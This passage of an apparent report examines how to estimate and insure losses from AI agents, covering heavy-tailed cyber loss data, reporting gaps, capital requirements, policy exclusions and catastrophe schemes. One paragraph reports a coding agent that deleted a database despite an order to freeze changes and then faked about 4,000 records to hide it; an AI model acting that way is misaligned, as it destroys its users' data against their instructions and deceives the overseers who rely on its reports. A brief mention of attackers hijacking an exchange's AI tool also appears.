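The disagreement over Advisen's data is harder to resolve, because a lognormal distribution can look like a power law with an infinite mean. Malavasi and colleagues list 719 malicious data breaches with a median loss of $530,000 and a mean of $24.9 million. For a lognormal with that median and mean, the Hill estimator would give a tail index of about 0.45 from the largest half of the losses and 0.86 from the largest 5%. An estimate below 1 therefore can't prove that the mean is infinite. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024)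 says nobody can be sure that the mean is infinite for any real data set, though it also says infinite-mean models fit several of them better.

An operator has trouble estimating the mean either way. Malavasi and colleagues also list 113 losses from unauthorized data collection, with a mean of $54.7 million. The spread of those losses implies that a single loss of roughly $5 billion makes up about four fifths of the total. Without it, the mean would be around $10 million.

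Henderson and colleagues extended their curve to events far larger than any in their claims data, treating the largest as a $2 billion loss. The last column shows each event's size divided by the expected wait for it.

| Size of event | Expected wait | Size divided by wait |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 4.2 years | $0.5 billion a year |
| $20 billion | 28 years | $0.7 billion a year |
| $200 billion | 206 years | $1.0 billion a year |
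| $2 trillion | 906 years | $2.2 billion a year |

Larger events add more to the average annual loss than smaller ones do, so the average has no limit unless something caps the losses. Henderson and colleagues still find their estimate of one $200 billion cyber loss in 206 years encouraging, because natural disasters have cost that much more often. But the estimated wait has a standard deviation of 621 years. The record also includes nine cyber losses of at least $10 billion in 28 years, while the curve predicts about one. Henderson and colleagues reply that most of those losses date from before 2005.

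Dollar losses may also have a lighter tail than victim counts, since larger breaches tend to cost less per record. If doubling the number of victims raises the total cost by less than about 67%, a tail index of 0.74 for victims implies an index above 1 for dollars.

### Three large failures

On August 1, 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The software sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 from customers, so the loss averaged about $115 per order. A check that estimated the dollar risk of each order separately might have approved them all.

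The July 2025 database deletion by Replit's coding agent has no comparable dollar figure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent had been told to freeze all changes, and that it faked about 4,000 records after the deletion to cover it up. The paper doesn't put a price on the damage, and it notes that public incident databases rarely if ever give exact costs.

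In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance hack* (Randall, 2026) reports that the exchange confirmed the amount and that investigators blamed a North Korean group. *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that Binance had replenished 98% of the affected token assets by October 31. Replenishing the assets protects customers, but it doesn't mean that anyone recovered the stolen money.

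The attackers had hijacked one of Binance's AI tools, and accounts differ on how much this mattered. The headline of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, attributes the hack to staff who let AI write their code. Binance lists the AI tool as one of three things the attackers used, along with a fake job interview and a tampered developer tool, according to Constantin (2026) in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*.

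Anyone compiling a record of agent losses has to decide whether to count the theft. It is far larger than any other agent loss in public reports, so if it is included, the average depends almost entirely on it.

Adding the Binance theft to Advisen's 3,792 usable cyber losses would raise their average from about $11.1 million to $12.8 million. Seven weeks before Binance confirmed the amount, Henderson and colleagues had assumed that the largest cyber losses would always involve more than one victim. But Binance alone lost more than three times as much as the costliest event in their claims data.

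### Why the records mislead

Advisen had collected 132,126 cyber events, but Malavasi and colleagues could use only about 3% of them because the rest lacked a dollar amount or basic facts about the company. Companies also avoid reporting cyber events that could damage their reputation, so many never reach a database.

Missing losses distort the tail index when the chance that a loss is reported depends on its size. Suppose the true index is 1.1, and a loss ten times larger is twice as likely to become public. The recorded losses will have an index of about 0.8, which wrongly suggests an infinite mean. If companies instead settle large cases privately, so that a loss ten times larger is half as likely to become public, the index will appear to be about 1.4, and the tail will look much safer than it is. Small and large losses both go unreported in these ways, and nobody knows which gap has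 the larger effect.

Records of agent failures have their own gaps. Trout and colleagues note that an agent may keep producing plausible but wrong results without visibly failing, so its operator may never record a loss. Many lawsuits end in private settlements, often years after the event. Trout and colleagues also cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits.

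An insurer's own claims records are more complete, but they omit losses below the deductible and record larger losses only up to the policy limit. With a $10,000 deductible and a $1 million limit, a $5,000 loss never appears and a $40 million loss appears as $1 million.

To turn a count of losses into a probability, an analyst also needs to know how many actions the agents took. Ten deleted databases in a year would be alarming if agents had performed 10,000 database conversions, but not if they had performed 100 million. Operators rarely publish these totals.

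Old records may also describe agents much weaker than current ones. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of task that an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, which is an eightfold increase in a year. An agent that could only suggest a database change last year may have permission to make one now. An advantage of this pace is that developers replace faulty systems before losses can build up for decades, as they did with toxic chemicals.

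Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool their claims in a shared database and governments to require reports of severe incidents, the ones companies have the strongest reason to hide. They also propose a voluntary, anonymous system for reporting near misses, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. Their best precedent is anaesthesia in the United States, where insurers and doctors pooled malpractice claims and used them to write safety rules. Deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though better equipment and training could explain part of the fall. Claims data on AI agents would also go out of date much sooner.

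### Fewer incidents per use, but larger ones

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout and several co-authors work, tried to measure whether AI is becoming more reliable. It built an incident index from public incident reports, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, and a usage index from user numbers, messages, computing volume and business spending. From 2023 to 2025 the incident index rose 3.8-fold and the usage index 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

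The direction of the change stayed the same when AIUC removed any one source, but its size is doubtful. In the only comparison within a single company, the ratio of OpenAI's moderation actions and reports to its message volume fell by just 12.5% between 2024 and 2025. The incident index also mixes actual harms with misuse that companies stopped, and most of the usage data cover consumers rather than agents working in businesses. AIUC issues a safety standard for agents and has an interest in a growing insurance market, though it openly acknowledges these weaknesses in the report.

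The index counts incidents without regard to their cost. If incidents become 80% rarer but five times as expensive on average, the expected loss per use stays the same.

Trout and colleagues think the largest losses are growing. Their examples run from an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to a 2025 lawsuit by a solar company, which says it lost tens of millions of dollars in contracts because of false statements by Google's AI search. They expect wrongful-death suits to settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each.

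The largest loss would grow somewhat even if the tail stayed the same, because a larger set of incidents is more likely to include an extreme one. With a tail index of 1.1, 3.8 times as many incidents would typically make the largest loss about 3.4 times as large. The jump from a refund to a multimillion-dollar contract is far bigger. But the later figures are mostly claims and forecasts rather than established losses, and several of the cases involve chatbots that only gave answers, so they are weak evidence about agents that make payments or delete files.

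### What a heavy tail costs an insurer

An insurer must hold capital for bad years, and regulators typically base the minimum on the losses expected in the worst year out of 200. Trout and colleagues explain that a heavier tail therefore makes insurance more expensive even when the expected loss stays the same.

Suppose an insurer covers 100 firms with independent losses, and each firm has an expected loss of $100,000 a year. Investors want a 10% return on the capital they put up. The last column shows the same rare risk when the insurer pays no more than $50 million per firm.

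| | 10% chance of $1 million | 1-in-10,000 chance of $1 billion | The same, with a $50 million limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected claims, all firms | $10 million | $10 million | $0.5 million |
| Claims in a 1-in-200 year | $18 million | $1 billion | $50 million |
| Capital above expected claims | $8 million | $990 million | $49.5 million |
| Premium per firm | $108,000 | $1.09 million | $54,500 |

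Without a limit, the firm with the rare risk would pay almost 11 times its expected loss, and few firms would buy at that price. Adding more firms would normally reduce the capital needed for each, but the earlier pooling results showed that it doesn't when the tail is heavy enough. Agents' losses also may not be independent. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business use, so one faulty model could cause claims from thousands of customers.

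### What insurers cover and exclude

As of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was in policies that don't mention AI, according to Trout and colleagues, some of whom work for the insurers QBE and Generali. Insurers call this silent coverage. They may have to pay for an agent's mistake under a cyber or liability policy even though they never priced that risk.

Many insurers are now removing cover for generative AI. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, filed forms effective in January 2026 that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have also filed exclusions, and state regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms. The standard definition of generative AI covers any machine-learning system that can create content or responses,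 which is broad enough to include agents built on language models.

| Policy | An agent's losses |
|---|---|
| Older policy that doesn't mention AI | Possibly covered, but open to dispute |
| General liability policy with the new exclusion | Not covered if the exclusion applies |
| Cyber policy with an AI extension | Covered, often up to a lower limit |
| Separate AI policy | Covered for listed failures, up to $50 million at most |

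Some insurers also exclude failures that start with the model's supplier, since these could affect many customers at once. This exclusion is hard to apply. If an agent sends a payment to the wrong account, an adjuster needs detailed logs to tell whether the cause was the model, the operator's instructions or an out-of-date customer file.

### What a premium adds to an agent's estimate

An insurer loses money if it underestimates risk, so it has a better incentive to estimate accurately than a team that wants its agent's action approved. It also sees losses at many companies. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident in every 400 reactor-years, while a government report put the figure at one in 20,000. Trout and colleagues cite a later study that found the insurers' estimate was of the right order of magnitude.

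But an agent that treats a premium as an expected loss can estimate too high or too low. The $54,500 premium in the last column of the capital table is almost 11 times the expected claim of $5,000, because most of it pays for capital. It is also little more than half of the firm's true expected loss of $100,000, because the policy doesn't cover the $950 million above the limit. That uncovered part accounts for $95,000 of the $100,000, and the firm has to estimate it itself. A firm with few assets may not do so, since it couldn't pay such a loss anyway.

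Real cyber policies leave large gaps too. Trout and colleagues report that insured businesses recover only 28% of their losses in the average breach.

An annual premium is also a poor guide to the risk of a single action. If the agent takes 100,000 actions a year, the $54,500 premium averages about 55 cents per action, but nearly all the risk may come from a few dozen database deletions. The insurer's conditions could be more useful for a gate than its price. For example, if an insurer charges much less when the agent can't reach the backups, the operator learns which safeguard the insurer thinks matters most.

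Trout and colleagues propose using tests to price insurance for agents until enough claims accumulate. Ordinary trials would show how often an agent fails, and red teaming, in which testers try to make it fail, would show how bad a failure could be. Both have the same weaknesses as an operator's own tests, so the agent's permissions are still a better guide to the largest loss it could cause.

### Cover for catastrophes

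Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below about $50 billion and almost none above that. They suggest four ways to fill the gap:

- AI developers could form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as nuclear operators did. Members would have a reason to inspect each other, since each would help pay for the others' accidents.
- Insurers could sell catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens. These are expensive and make up only about 0.5% of the cyber insurance market.
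- Lawmakers could make developers strictly liable for certain catastrophes and spread whatever the responsible company can't pay across the industry.
- Governments could pay for losses above a set amount, in return for security and disclosure requirements.

The Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear accidents, is the model for combining private and public cover. Ordinary insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry together pays about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. Under an AI scheme with layers of the same size, a $6.3 billion loss would use up the first layer and take $5.8 billion from the second.

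Buyers of a catastrophe bond have to estimate the chance of a disaster before they can agree on a price. Nuclear operators can fund the industry's layer without such an estimate, because they pay their shares only after an accident and the law limits how much each one owes.
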